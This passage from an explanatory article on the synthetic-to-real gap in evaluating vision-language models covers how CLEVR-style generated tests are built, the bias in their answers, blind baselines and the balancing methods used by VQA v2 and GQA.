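# The gap between synthetic and real images in testing vision-language models

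## What is meant by a gap between synthetic and real images?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and either writes text or scores how well an image and a text match. Chatbots that can describe a photograph are VLMs. Researchers test these models on photographs and on synthetic images, which are drawn by code, rendered by 3D software, or produced by an image-generating model. The same model often scores differently on the two kinds of image. This difference is the synthetic-to-real gap, and researchers treat it as evidence of how well a model performs on images unlike those in its training data.

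Much of the testing uses visual question answering. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) set out this task in *VQA*. A system receives an image and a question in ordinary language, such as "How many slices of pizza are there?" about a photograph, and has to return a correct answer in ordinary language. They collected ten human answers to every question and gave a system full credit if its answer matched at least three of them, and partial credit if it matched one or two.

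*RealityBench* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026) asks VLMs to read a tape measure in both synthetic images and photographs. The synthetic images, rendered in the 3D program Blender, show a tape standing on a roof beside a solar panel, and the model has to give the reading where the tape meets the panel's frame. The photographs show a real tape held against monitors, benches, a car battery and other everyday objects, with the question in the same form. The program's placement of the tape determines the correct answer for each render, but for the photographs somebody had to take 133 readings with a caliper or by careful eye. An answer within an eighth of an inch counts as correct. On the renders, 26 models averaged 11% accuracy, and the best reached 36%. Tape reading was also the hardest of the three tasks tested on photographs.

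### Kinds of synthetic image

The word "synthetic" covers pictures that have very little in common, and a result on one kind may not hold for another.

The simplest synthetic images are flat drawings of abstract shapes. *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) uses 7 × 7 grids of near-identical items, one of which differs in colour, size or orientation. Diagrams made with charting or chemistry software are also flat drawings, but they depict less abstract things.

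To make a 3D render, a program places solid objects in a virtual space, adds lights and a camera, and computes the resulting picture. The best-known renders in this field come from *CLEVR* (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2016), whose scenes hold three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. *BYO-Eval* (Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni, 2025) used renders of chess pieces and playing cards, so it could add blur or move the camera back one step at a time while keeping everything else in the scene fixed. Both used procedural generation, in which a program samples the parameters of a scene and then draws it, so there is an exact record of what every image contains.

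Photorealistic simulation uses the same kind of software but imitates a camera in much more detail. To model a phone held by a worker, Perrault and colleagues sampled a lens and sensor size for each scene, made the autofocus lock onto the wrong spot in 15% of frames, added hand shake to another 15%, and then added sensor noise and JPEG compression.

Text-to-image models generate pictures from written descriptions. Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026), in *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to make crowded indoor scenes because their photographs were mostly of the outdoors. They rejected two other generators, partly for following prompts less faithfully. Generated pictures can look much more like photographs than a CLEVR scene does, but they come without an exact record of their contents, because a picture may depart from its prompt. People therefore had to mark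 the objects in each picture and answer the questions by hand, as they would for a photograph.

Finally, a program can alter an existing image or paste one image into another. Mundra and colleagues greyed out or painted over distracting objects, and models then did better. *Lost in Reality* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) placed charts and diagrams from existing tests on pictures of paper sheets, screens and projected slides. An image generator drew only the empty sheet or screen. Ordinary code then warped the original figure onto it, because a generator that redraws a figure can change a number unnoticed.

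### The image and the question have separate sources

The term "synthetic benchmark" is ambiguous because a test's questions can come from a program or from people, whatever the source of its images. Five datasets cover the four combinations. CLEVR pairs rendered images with questions that a program builds from templates, such as "How many objects are either small cylinders or metal things?" *Visual Reasoning with Natural Language* (Zhou, Suhr and Artzi, 2017) describes NLVR, which pairs drawings of shapes with sentences that people wrote and that a system must judge true or false. For CLEVR-Humans, Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, asked crowd workers to write new questions about CLEVR's images. *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) pairs photographs with questions that a program generates from scene graphs, which list the objects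 in an image with their attributes and relations. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) introduces VQA v2, where people wrote the questions and most questions come with two similar photographs that have different answers.

| | A program writes the question | People write the wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Generated image** | CLEVR | NLVR, CLEVR-Humans |
| **Photograph** | GQA | VQA v2 |

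If a model does worse on CLEVR than on VQA v2, the cause could be the rendered images or the questions, which are much longer in CLEVR than those people ask about photographs. This comparison runs diagonally across the table, so both the images and the language change. To isolate the effect of the images, one has to compare datasets within a column. Agrawal and colleagues did this early on by collecting questions about 50,000 clip-art scenes as well as photographs, with the same instructions to the question writers. The two sets of questions began in much the same ways.

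Comparing datasets within the same column is still not enough, because their content can differ. CLEVR and GQA are both in the left-hand column, but CLEVR has three shapes, while GQA has a vocabulary of 2,690 objects, attributes and relations. A paired comparison is stricter because it changes the source of the image but keeps the question, the answer and as much of the content as possible the same.

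Some tests also fit more than one category in the table. Mundra and colleagues used a program to fill question templates, but human annotators supplied the phrases that identify the object in question ("the plant whose pot is vertically striped with yellow and white"). The questions covered both photographs and generated pictures.

### Domains and domain shift

The term "domain" comes from older work in machine learning and refers to a family of images that share a source or style, such as photographs, renders or sketches. *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) formally defines a domain as a joint probability distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y. This distribution determines how often each input appears and which answers go with it. In visual question answering, the input includes the question, so two tests can belong to different domains in the formal sense even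 when their images are of the same kind.

Domain shift is a difference between the distributions that the training data and the test data come from. It can occur without synthetic data. Zhou and colleagues recount a result by Torralba and Efros, who trained a classifier on one image collection, Caltech101, to recognise people. The classifier was 99.6% accurate on that collection and 11.8% accurate on another, LabelMe.

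Domain generalisation means doing well on a domain that was absent from training, which Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021) call an "unseen" test domain in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*. This is harder than domain adaptation, where the developer may use some data from the target domain to adjust the model. The usual test leaves one domain out. For example, a model might be trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then tested on sketches with no further adjustment. The switch from synthetic to real images is one of many such shifts and has been much studied. Researchers have, for instance, used frames from the video game GTA5 to train models to label every pixel of a street scene, then tested them on Cityscapes, a set of photographs of real streets.

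All of this assumes that the contents of the training data are known. They are easy to check for a small classifier, but outsiders can seldom check them for a large commercial VLM, whose training set may already include many renders or sketches. The presence of supposedly unseen kinds of images in the training data is called domain contamination, which casts doubt on whether a good score on those kinds shows generalisation.

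### The size of the gap, its sign, and the order of the models

The synthetic-to-real gap is a subtraction:

gap = accuracy on photographs − accuracy on synthetic images

A model that answers 70% of questions correctly on photographs and 60% on renders has a gap of +10 percentage points. A negative gap means that the synthetic images were easier.

The gap can be positive or negative. *What's in Common?* (2025) reports scores for the same models on real and synthetic scenes. The synthetic scenes have varied backgrounds and show each arrangement from several camera angles. The synthetic scenes were generally harder, so the gap is positive. The paper suggests that this is partly because they were further from the models' training data and partly because they were odder, with green marble backgrounds and a rubber duck the size of a remote control.

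Dahou and colleagues found the reverse with their grids of shapes. On the task of naming the feature that makes one item stand out, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 47.6 on photographs and 89.2 on the grids, a gap of about −42. (The scores are F1 scores, which penalise both missed and spurious answers.) Yet LLaVA 1.6, a much smaller model, scored 24.5 on the photographs and 16.3 on the grids, a gap of about +8. The images probably don't account for all of GPT-4o's gap, because the question about the grids was also easier. It offered three features to choose from, only one of which was right, while the question about the photographs offered seven, and several could be right at once.

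The sign of the gap also depends on the order of subtraction. Fan and colleagues define a "form gap" as accuracy on a clean digital figure minus accuracy on the same figure in a real-world setting. When they photographed figures on actual screens and paper, 23 open models scored 12.4 points lower on average, a form gap of +12.4. The clean figure is the synthetic image here, so subtracting synthetic accuracy from photograph accuracy gives −12.4.

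A gap in points says nothing by itself about whether the two kinds of image put models in the same order. Take three models that score 80, 70 and 60 on photographs. If they score 60, 50 and 40 on renders, every one of them has a gap of +20, and anyone choosing the best model would choose the same one from either test. If instead they score 60, 70 and 80 on renders, the average gap is zero and the order has turned upside down. The usual measure of agreement in order is Spearman's rank correlation, which without ties is

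ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's rank on one test and its rank on the other. It equals 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, so the two cases above give 1 and −1.

Real results tend to look more like the first case, at least where the synthetic images are realistic. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) compares 50 photographs with 50 photorealistic synthetic scenes. The models' agreement scores are lower on the synthetic scenes, but their ranking does not change. Perrault and colleagues measured ρ between 0.63 and 0.79 across 22 models on their three matched questions. This agreement is good but not perfect, so two models with similar scores on the renders may well swap places on photographs. A large gap is acceptable for choosing between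 models if the order holds, but not for deciding whether a model reads tape measures reliably enough to use on a real roof, because that depends on the score itself.

### Two experiments called synthetic-to-real

The gap described so far is the difference between a finished model's scores on photographs and on synthetic images. "Synthetic-to-real" also refers to experiments that train a model on one kind of image and test it on the other, such as training on GTA5 and testing on Cityscapes.

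Guan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Real Data Closes Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Optical Chemical Structure Recognition*, ran it with a VLM. They took Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, and trained it further to convert drawings of molecules into a machine-readable code, using only drawings that chemistry software had produced. On four sets of such software drawings it got the molecule exactly right 94% of the time on average. On four sets from outside the software, including journal figures and patents, the average was 23%. Most of its answers on the journal figures were chemically valid. They just described the wrong molecule. ("Real" here means that the drawing comes from the world's actual documents. Most of these pictures are not photographs of anything.)

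With real images first, that is a gap of −71 points, but it measures something different from GPT-4o's −42. Guan and colleagues chose the additional training data themselves, so they know it included no real documents, and the fall in accuracy shows how little the software drawings taught the model about other people's drawings. Dahou and colleagues did no training. They compared two sets of test questions on a model whose training data they did not choose, and their gap would be large and negative even for a model that generalised perfectly if the photographs were simply harder.

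The training experiment can also be used to look for ways to improve models. *VisionFoundry* (2026) considers whether synthetic examples aimed at basic visual skills could help, since collections of natural images may not vary enough to teach those skills. Success would mean higher scores on real images after training on synthetic ones, which does not require any fixed model to have a small gap. Training on renders could improve a model's scores on photographs even if it scores far lower on renders, and might not help a model that scores the same on both.

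## How is a test made from generated images?

The usual method comes from CLEVR, which Johnson and colleagues built to test which kinds of visual reasoning a system can do. A program draws a scene, writes a question about it and computes the correct answer, so nobody has to look at the image to work it out.

### From scene graph to picture

The program starts with a scene graph. It picks between three and ten objects and gives each one a random shape, size, material, colour and position on a flat ground. CLEVR has three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colours, which make 96 kinds of object, such as a small green rubber cube. The graph also records whether each object is to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind every other object.

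When placed, objects may not intersect, and each must be at least partly visible. The centres of any two objects must also be slightly apart in the picture, both horizontally and vertically, because otherwise it could be unclear which was further left. One object is defined as "behind" another if it lies further along the camera's viewing direction, projected onto the ground. Johnson and colleagues chose this definition because they found it difficult to generate spatial questions that matched how people use such words.

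Blender then renders the scene, with small random shifts in the position of the lights and the camera. The finished dataset has 100,000 images.

### From question family to answer

Every CLEVR question has a functional program, a chain of small operations such as "keep only the red objects" or "count what is left". The questions belong to 90 families, each with one program template and an average of four sentence templates. In the template for "How many red things are there?", the colour slot holds "red" and the material slot is empty, so the program filters by colour alone and then counts. The generator picks a family, fills its slots, runs the program on the scene graph and stores the result as the correct answer. This produced nearly a million questions, of which 853,554 are distinct.

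Johnson and colleagues work through the question "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" for a scene with a small brown cube at the front, a grey cylinder behind it and a large brown cube at the back. The program does the following:

1. Take all three objects.
2. Keep the cylinders, which leaves one object.
3. Check that there is exactly one.
4. Find everything behind it. Only the large cube qualifies, because the small one is in front.
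5. Keep the cubes. The large cube stays.
6. Check again that there is exactly one.
7. Return its colour, brown.

If the scene had a second cylinder, the check at step 3 would fail and the generator would flag the question as ill-posed, because "the cylinder" could refer to either one. A question can also be degenerate, meaning that part of it is unnecessary. If the small cube were missing, "the cube" would be enough to identify the object, and the question would not need to mention the cylinder.

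Most ways of filling the slots give an ill-posed or degenerate question. Trying them at random and throwing the bad ones away would take far too long, because a template can have up to 19 slots. With just three possible values in each, that makes more than a billion combinations. The generator uses a depth-first search instead, filling in values step by step and consulting the scene graph as it goes. If a scene has no sphere, the search drops every question about the colour of something beside a sphere without trying the remaining slots. (The generator also discards some well-formed questions to even out the answers, which is a matter for the next section.)

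The programs also help researchers analyse results. In the example, both cubes are brown, so a model that ignored the words "behind the cylinder" and named the colour of either cube would still be right. Johnson and colleagues detected such cases by deleting steps from a program and checking whether the answer changed. They called the shortest program that still gave the right answer the "effective question". On questions about an object's attributes, the accuracy of the systems they tested in 2016 did not depend on the length of the full program, but it fell as the effective question got longer. Without the programs, long questions would have seemed no harder than short ones.

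### How exact is the answer key?

People who label photographs leave things out and disagree about names. Hudson and Manning built GQA's questions from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs that annotators had described in free text. Before generating questions, they had to merge the descriptions into one vocabulary and delete doubtful relations, using object detectors, word statistics and manual checks. They used a bare phrase such as "the bear" only when object detectors confirmed there was only one. They also avoided questions such as "What is on the table?", since several answers could be right. People still answered only 89.3% of the questions correctly.

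CLEVR avoids these problems because its scene graph lists everything in the picture, but correct answers also depend on how the questions are generated. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), which extends CLEVR's generator with more colours and shapes, describes the resulting questions as having "noise-free ground truth by construction". In *VLM-UQBench* (2026), however, Wang, Chen and colleagues wrote new templates for CLEVR's scene graphs and generated 600 questions, with a filter for ambiguous ones. Their audit found 138 faulty questions. In 21 of them, the stored answer contradicted the scene. Most of the others asked about an object that the wording did not single out, a fault that CLEVR's uniqueness check is meant to catch. Even so, the audit could check every question against a complete scene graph, which photographs do not have.

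Even with an exact answer key, a test needs a sensible scoring method. The same audit team found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, would have scored 12.7% on counting if the scorer had only searched each reply for the correct string. It scored 98.7% with their more careful scorer, which converts number words to digits, among other things.

A scene graph can also supply answers about views that nobody has rendered. In *CVT-Bench*, Vellamcheti, Kothapalli and colleagues (2026) show a model one view of a scene and ask how the objects would be arranged for an observer who had moved 45°, 90° and so on around it. The answers follow from the objects' coordinates. They also test real rooms, but for those they needed a collection that already had 3D annotations.

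### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose a model miscounts the giraffes in a photograph. There may have been too many of them, or they may have been far away, half hidden or badly lit. Photographs differ in all these ways at once, so an average score over a thousand of them does not show which difference matters.

Arnould and colleagues designed BYO-Eval to separate such factors, taking the eye test as their model. The user writes a configuration file that gives each property of the scene either a fixed value or a range. If the properties that vary have sets of values V₁ to Vₙ, the program renders every combination:

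D = V₁ × V₂ × … × Vₙ

One test of counting under blur, for example, used several rendered images for each of the 20 combinations of one to four objects and five levels of blur.

The simplest series varies only the number of chess pieces on a board, from 1 to 21, with ten images for each number. The model is told that this is not a real game and asked how many pieces there are. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, was right every time up to five pieces. From six to 15 pieces it was off by about one on average, usually counting too many, and its errors grew beyond 15. Running all 210 images cost $0.44 and took about twelve minutes.

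A larger run with 40 images for each number and a different introductory prompt gave these accuracies:

| Model | 1–4 pieces | 5–9 pieces | 10–21 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 75% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87% | 58% | 40% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75% | 61% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 50% | 12% | 7% |

Every model clearly does worse as the number of pieces grows, but twenty pieces on a board also stand closer together than three do and are more likely to overlap in the picture. The result also depends on the kind of object. GPT-4.1 tended to overcount chess pieces but undercounted playing cards, by more than one on average when there were 10 to 15 cards. So the series shows where this model starts to miscount chess pieces on a rendered board, not a general limit on how high it can count.

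Generated scenes can also separate properties that nearly always occur together in photographs. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) does this with blocks on a plain ground, much like CLEVR's. The question for one scene is whether a pink cube would fit between two other objects. In the image, the cube is 132 pixels wide and the gap is 60, but the cube is nearer the camera. Measured on the ground, the cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap is 1.85, so the cube would fit easily. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that it would not.

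Each of Dan's five relations, such as "taller" and "fits", has a cue in the flat picture that a model could use as a shortcut. If the objects are placed at random, the cue is right 82–99% of the time for four of the five relations, so a model could rely on it and score well without being detected. Dan adjusted the sampling so that the cue was right for exactly half the statements. At medium difficulty and low reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 was right on 96% of the statements where the cue was right and 61% of those where it was wrong, a gap of 35 points. The gap was 25 points for Gemini and 21 for Claude. The problem extends beyond images of blocks. On photographs from CV-Bench, an existing test, the three models lost 10 to 22 points when the object lower in the frame was farther away, the reverse of the usual pattern.

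The paper acknowledges that Dan's design has its own confounds. To make two touching objects look separate, the generator has to hide the point of contact, so every misleading "touching" item also involves an obstructed view. Many of the misleading "between" items are close to the dividing line between true and false. Without these two relations, the differences shrink to 27, 21 and 12 points.

The test's answers are exact only under the program's definitions of the relations. For example, the program counts an object as "between" two others if it lies within a certain angle of the line joining them. When Dan gave the models every object's ground coordinates but not this rule, they still made errors on "between", partly because they read the word more loosely. With the coordinates and numerical definitions of all five relations, they got 99 to 100% of the whole test right.

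### Fresh images

Photographic tests are usually public and fixed, so their images and answers can end up in a model's training data. Arnould and colleagues cite an earlier finding that VLMs can score over 40% on MMMU, a multiple-choice test of university subjects, without processing the images. This may be because test items leaked or because some questions can be guessed from the text.

A generator can produce a new set of images on demand. Dan made a second medium-level set from a different random seed and found differences of 20 to 35 points, about the same as before, so the result did not depend on one set of images.

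Generating new images protects a test against memorised answers but not against domain contamination, where a model has trained on the same kind of images. CLEVR's code is public, and *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* describes using an extended version to render roughly a million scenes as training data. A model trained on those scenes would never have seen a particular test image, but it would have trained extensively on the same colours, shapes, lighting and style of question.

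### A very small world

Hudson and Manning object that CLEVR has so few types of object and property that a system can memorise all the combinations. The 70,000 training images contain at least 210,000 objects, so a system sees each of the 96 combinations more than 2,000 times on average. A system that has seen thousands of red cubes need not learn what "red" and "cube" mean separately.

In 2016, Johnson and colleagues trained systems on scenes where cubes came only in grey, blue, brown and yellow, and cylinders only in red, green, purple and cyan. When they swapped the palettes, the best system's accuracy on the colour of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% to 51%. According to a survey, *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), many later systems that had almost perfect scores on ordinary CLEVR also did much worse after the swap.

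The objection is weaker for a general-purpose VLM that has not been trained specifically on CLEVR. *NePTune* (Kamali and Kordjamshidi, 2025) tested one such model, InternVL2.5, on CLEVR, and it scored 90.3%. Two systems that had learned their concepts from CLEVR scored 99.5% and 99.7%. Wang and colleagues tested newer models on the questions that passed their audit. The table shows results for InternVL2.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash by question type. The two models answered different questions, so these scores can't be used to rank them.

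| The question asks | InternVL2.5, CLEVR's own questions | Gemini 3.8 Flash, new questions on CLEVR scenes |
|---|---|---|
| for an attribute of an object | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| whether an object exists | 87.1% | 99.2% |
| how many objects there are | 74.6% | 89.3% |
| to compare two attributes | 98.6% | – |
| to compare two numbers | 90.9% | – |
| about spatial relations | – | 26.8% |

Most of what CLEVR originally showed to be hard is now fairly easy. In 2016 the best system got 52% of the counting questions right and did no better than chance at comparing two objects' attributes. The 26.8% is less alarming than it looks, because it rests on only 56 questions and Wang and colleagues scored only the first 20 tokens (short pieces of text) of each reply, which cut some answers off. Many of CLEVR's own questions also involve left, right, in front and behind, and InternVL2.5 could not have reached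 90% without handling most of those. Models have more room to improve on Dan's harder spatial statements. On the medium level, overall accuracy was 86% for Claude Opus 5.5, 82% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 79% for GPT-5.5.

Johnson and colleagues warned that accuracy on CLEVR was "not an end goal in itself", because a hand-crafted system with built-in knowledge of CLEVR's world might do well and be useless anywhere else, and they wanted people to use it alongside other tests. Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei (2026), in *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models*, show how small that world is. They report that 64 handwritten logical rules, applied to CLEVR's scene graphs, answer 100% of a sample of 200 questions, while 57 handwritten rules for GQA reach 77.5%. The rules use the annotations, not the images, so the result concerns only the reasoning half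 of the task. But it means that a model that reads a CLEVR scene correctly needs very little else to answer the questions.

The GQA figure is not a fixed limit either. Starting from an empty file, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote rules within an hour that answered 98.8% of the GQA questions. Questions about photographs become much easier once somebody has written down what is in them. The remaining difficulty is recognising thousands of kinds of objects, which CLEVR, with its three shapes, hardly tests.

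Newer generators try to build larger simulated worlds. In *InfiniBench* (2025), a user describes a scene in plain language, and a language model translates the description into constraints on the scene's contents and layout. An optimiser then tries to lay out a physically plausible 3D scene that meets the constraints, which the language model revises over several rounds. Finally, the program plans a camera path suited to the task and renders a video. RealityBench similarly makes rendering more realistic by simulating a phone camera. A drawback of plausible scenes is that a model can guess where some objects are without using the images, because pans, for example, are usually near the stove.

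## How is the distribution of answers controlled?

A model can often answer a visual question without looking at the image, because some answers are much more common than others. The score of a model that sees the question but not the image is called a blind baseline. *Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering Based on Attributes and External Knowledge* (2016) lists the scores of early systems on the first VQA dataset, now called VQA v1. A neural network that received only the questions scored 48.9%, and one that also received the photographs scored 54.1%. On yes/no questions, the photographs raised the score by less than one point, from 78.1% to 79.0%.

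Part of the problem is how people write questions. The writers for VQA v1 were looking at the photograph, so they asked whether there was a clock tower only when there was one. For questions that begin "Do you see a", Goyal and colleagues found that always answering "yes" scores 87%. The dataset's clip-art scenes have the same problem. Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015), in *Yin and Yang*, found that always answering "no" scores 98% on questions that begin "Are there leaves on", because people tended to ask about leaves when the trees were bare.

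### How much does the question give away?

Question-conditional bias is the degree to which the question alone makes some answers more likely than others. For a test made of question families, a simple way to measure it is to ask how well a guesser would do by always giving the commonest answer in each family:

blind accuracy = Σ_f w_f · max_a P(a | f)

Here w_f is the share of the test's questions that belong to family f, and P(a | f) is the share of that family's questions whose correct answer is a. Human-written questions don't come in families, so researchers usually group them by their opening words.

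Balancing the answers over the whole test isn't enough. Suppose half the questions begin "Is there a clock" and always have the answer "yes", while the other half begin "Is the man standing" and always have the answer "no". Both answers are equally common, but someone could get every question right by reading only the opening words. In the real data, the answer was "yes" to 98% of the questions with the first opening and "no" to 69% of those with the second. Goyal and colleagues therefore tried to balance P(A | Q), the distribution of answers given the question, and not just the overall distribution P(A).

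A difference in blind accuracy can produce a synthetic-to-real gap by itself. Suppose a model can see the answer to half the questions in any test and guesses the rest. If its guesses are right 50% of the time on photographs and 20% of the time on renders, it will score 75% on photographs and 60% on renders, a gap of +15 points even though it sees equally well in both.

### Two images for every question

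One remedy is to find a second image that changes the answer. Zhang and colleagues did this first with clip art, which anyone can rearrange. They showed workers a scene with a yes/no question and asked them to edit the scene as little as possible to flip the answer. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. About 6% of the test questions had to be left unchanged because the clip-art library lacked what was needed, such as rain.

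On the original scenes, a blind model scored 78.9% and the best model that was given the scenes scored 79.2%. On the balanced test set, a blind model trained on balanced scenes scored 63.3%, about the same as answering "no" every time (63.9%). VQA's partial credit lifts the last two scores above 50%.

Zhang and colleagues also used a stricter score that counts a pair as correct only if the model answers both scenes correctly. A blind model gives the same answer to both scenes, so its score is always zero. After training on the original data, the best model that saw the scenes got 9.8% of the pairs right, so almost all of its apparent skill on the original test had come from the questions. After training on the balanced data, it got 34.7% right.

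People could not easily edit photographs in 2016, so for VQA v2 Goyal and colleagues had workers find a second photograph for each question. A worker saw the 24 photographs most similar to the original, according to a neural network, and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question for the new photograph.

Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, often because the object was too small or the alternative answer was too rare, as with a banana that isn't yellow. For about another 9%, the new photograph had the same answer as the old one. According to Hudson and Manning, the method misses 29% of the questions.

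Pairing made the answers more even, raising their entropy within question types by 56%. (Entropy is zero when one answer is always right and highest when all answers are equally common.) The accuracy of Goyal and colleagues' blind model fell from 48.2% to 43.0%. But a blind model could still get 67% on yes/no questions and 27% on open questions other than counting. "2" was the answer to 31% of the "how many" questions in VQA v1's training set and still 27% in VQA v2's, according to Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2019) in *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering*.

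The pairs also show whether a model uses the images it is given. One system, trained on the original data, gave the same answer to both photographs in 59.9% of pairs and got both right in 13.5%. After training on the balanced data, it got both right in 17.7% of pairs but still gave the same answer to both in 49.4%.

### Discarding questions until the answers balance

A program that writes its own questions can balance the answers more easily, by generating too many questions and discarding some. CLEVR uses rejection sampling, which keeps each candidate question with a probability that depends on its answer. Suppose a question family has 800 questions with the answer "yes" and 200 with the answer "no". A blind model that always answers "yes" scores 80%. If the program keeps every "no" question and each "yes" question with probability 0.25, about 200 of each remain, and the model's score falls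 to about 50%.

For any number of answers, the rule that makes them equally common is

probability of keeping a question with answer a = c_min / c_a

where c_a is the number of candidates with answer a and c_min is the number with the rarest answer. The price in the example is 600 of the 1,000 questions. That hardly matters to a generator that can render more scenes and write more questions, but it matters a lot when people have to collect the images.

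Johnson and colleagues applied rejection sampling within each question family, because questions in a family share their wording. They then trained a network on the questions and answers, without the images, to see what it could still learn.

| The question asks | Possible answers | Blind network |
|---|---|---|
| for an object's size | 2 | about 50% |
| for its material | 2 | about 50% |
| for its shape | 3 | about 33.3% |
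| for its colour | 8 | about 12.5% |
| to compare two attributes | 2 | about 50% |
| whether an object exists | 2 | 60% |
| how many objects there are | 11 | 42% |

The network did no better than chance on the first five kinds of question. The other two show the limits of the method. "Yes" and "no" are equally common among the existence questions, but some questions in a family describe the object in more detail than others. A scene is less likely to contain a large red cube than a red cube, so a longer description may suggest that the answer is "no". The blind network could learn this even though the family as a whole was balanced.

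Counting questions are harder to balance because large counts are rare. Each scene holds only three to ten objects, and the questions ask about only some of them. Johnson and colleagues pushed the counts towards a uniform distribution but did not enforce one. In 2016, the best system scored 52% on counting, just ten points more than the network that was not shown the images.

Balancing the answers also does not prevent shortcuts that use the image. One CLEVR question asks for the material of a purple cube "in front of the yellow metal sphere". If the only purple cube in the front half of the picture is the right one, a model can find it without looking for the sphere. Johnson and colleagues identified such questions by rerunning each question's program with "in front of the sphere" replaced by "in the front half of the image" and checking whether the answer stayed the same. When they left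 these questions out, their best system did significantly worse on questions about attributes. A blind baseline cannot reveal these shortcuts, because a model needs the image to use them.

### Smoothing the answers to questions about photographs

Photographs reflect regularities in the world. Most tomatoes are red, so a test with as many blue tomatoes as red ones would need very unusual photographs. Hudson and Manning wanted GQA to keep some of these regularities while making guessing less successful, so they aimed for a smoother but not uniform distribution of answers.

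Each question is grouped by two labels. The global label is the type of answer, such as colour, and the local label adds the subject, such as apple colour. Both matter because answers can be balanced within a global label and still be predictable from the subject. Suppose a test asks equally often about the colours of bananas, tomatoes, grass and the sky. The four colours are equally common, so a guesser who knows only that the question asks for a colour scores 25%, but one who also reads the noun scores close to 100%.

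The algorithm smooths the global groups first and then the local ones. Within each group it works as follows:

1. Count the answers and sort them from the most to the least common.
2. Take the most common answer as the "head" and all the others as the "tail". If the head is more than b times as large as the tail, discard questions from the head at random until it is not.
3. Add the next answer to the head and repeat, going down the list.
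4. Throughout, keep the ratio between each answer's count and the next one's within a minimum and a maximum, so that the order of the answers never changes.

The number b controls how much of the original imbalance remains. In a made-up group of 1,000 questions about apples, the answer is red for 800, green for 100, yellow for 60 and brown for 40. With b set to 2, the first round has 800 questions in the head and 200 in the tail, so the algorithm cuts red to 400. Always guessing "red" now scores 67% instead of 80%. In the second round, the head is red and green together, with 500 questions against 100 in the tail. Cutting the head to 200 in proportion would leave 160 red and 40 green, so there would be fewer green answers than yellow ones. The limits in step 4 prevent that and keep red the most common answer and green the second most common, by smaller margins than before.

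This and a second step, which removed near-duplicate questions and adjusted the mix of question types, cut the number of questions from 22 million to 1.7 million. The entropy of the answers rose by 72%. Hudson and Manning then compared several baselines with people and with a network called MAC, the best model they tested.

| | All questions | Open questions | Questions with two options |
|---|---|---|---|
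| Commonest answer in each local group | 31.3% | 17.0% | 47.5% |
| Blind network | 41.1% | 22.7% | 61.9% |
| MAC | 54.1% | 38.9% | 71.2% |
| People | 89.3% | 87.4% | 91.2% |

(The paper's abstract gives 42.1% for the blind network.) Seeing the photographs raised the best model's score by 13 points, compared with about five in the early VQA v1 results. The blind network beat the guesser that gives the most common answer by ten points, so the formula for blind accuracy can understate how much a question reveals about its answer. The gap is partly due to questions that name the possible answers. On questions like "Is it red or green?", the blind network scored 57.2%, while the guesser, which often gave an answer that wasn't one of the options, scored 26.6%.

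Hudson and Manning defend leaving some bias in GQA. They criticise splitting VQA's questions so that the common answers in the training set are rare in the test set. They think this may unfairly punish models for learning something true about the data, since an educated guess is reasonable for people and machines when they know nothing else. However, GQA's average score still rewards such guesses. *Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should Vqa Expect Them To?* (2020) uses the remaining imbalance to split the balanced GQA questions into those whose answer is common within their group and those whose answer is rare, so that accuracy on rare answers can be measured separately.

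### What an ordinary blind test misses

The blind networks for VQA, CLEVR and GQA were each trained on questions from the dataset they were tested on. Most recent tests have no training set, so the usual check now is to give an existing language model the questions without the images. *MIRAGE* (2026) did this on a range of tests with four models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that they kept 70–80% of their accuracy. Chance accounts for some of that, since a model that scores 75% with the images on four-option questions would keep a third of its accuracy by guessing at random.

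A blind score covers only what the model knew beforehand. It can't show whether the answers follow a pattern that a model could learn, though test designers often conclude from a score close to chance that a test is safe. *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), for example, gave the language model Qwen3-8B only the text of its four-option questions, and the model scored 23.8%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The paper concludes that very little information leaks from the questions.

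Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, call any pattern that makes the image unnecessary a non-visual shortcut, and they distinguish two sources. Some shortcuts rest on knowledge, such as the usual height of a refrigerator. Others are statistical and come from the test itself, for example when one option is right far more often than the others. Their Test-set Stress-Test looks for the statistical kind by training a blind model on the test's own answers:

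1. Split the questions at random into five parts.
2. Take Qwen2-7B, a language model that cannot see images, and fine-tune it on the questions and correct answers from four parts, without any images.
3. Score it on the fifth part, which it has not trained on.
4. Repeat until every part has been the fifth part once, and average the scores.
5. Subtract the score of the same model without any fine-tuning.

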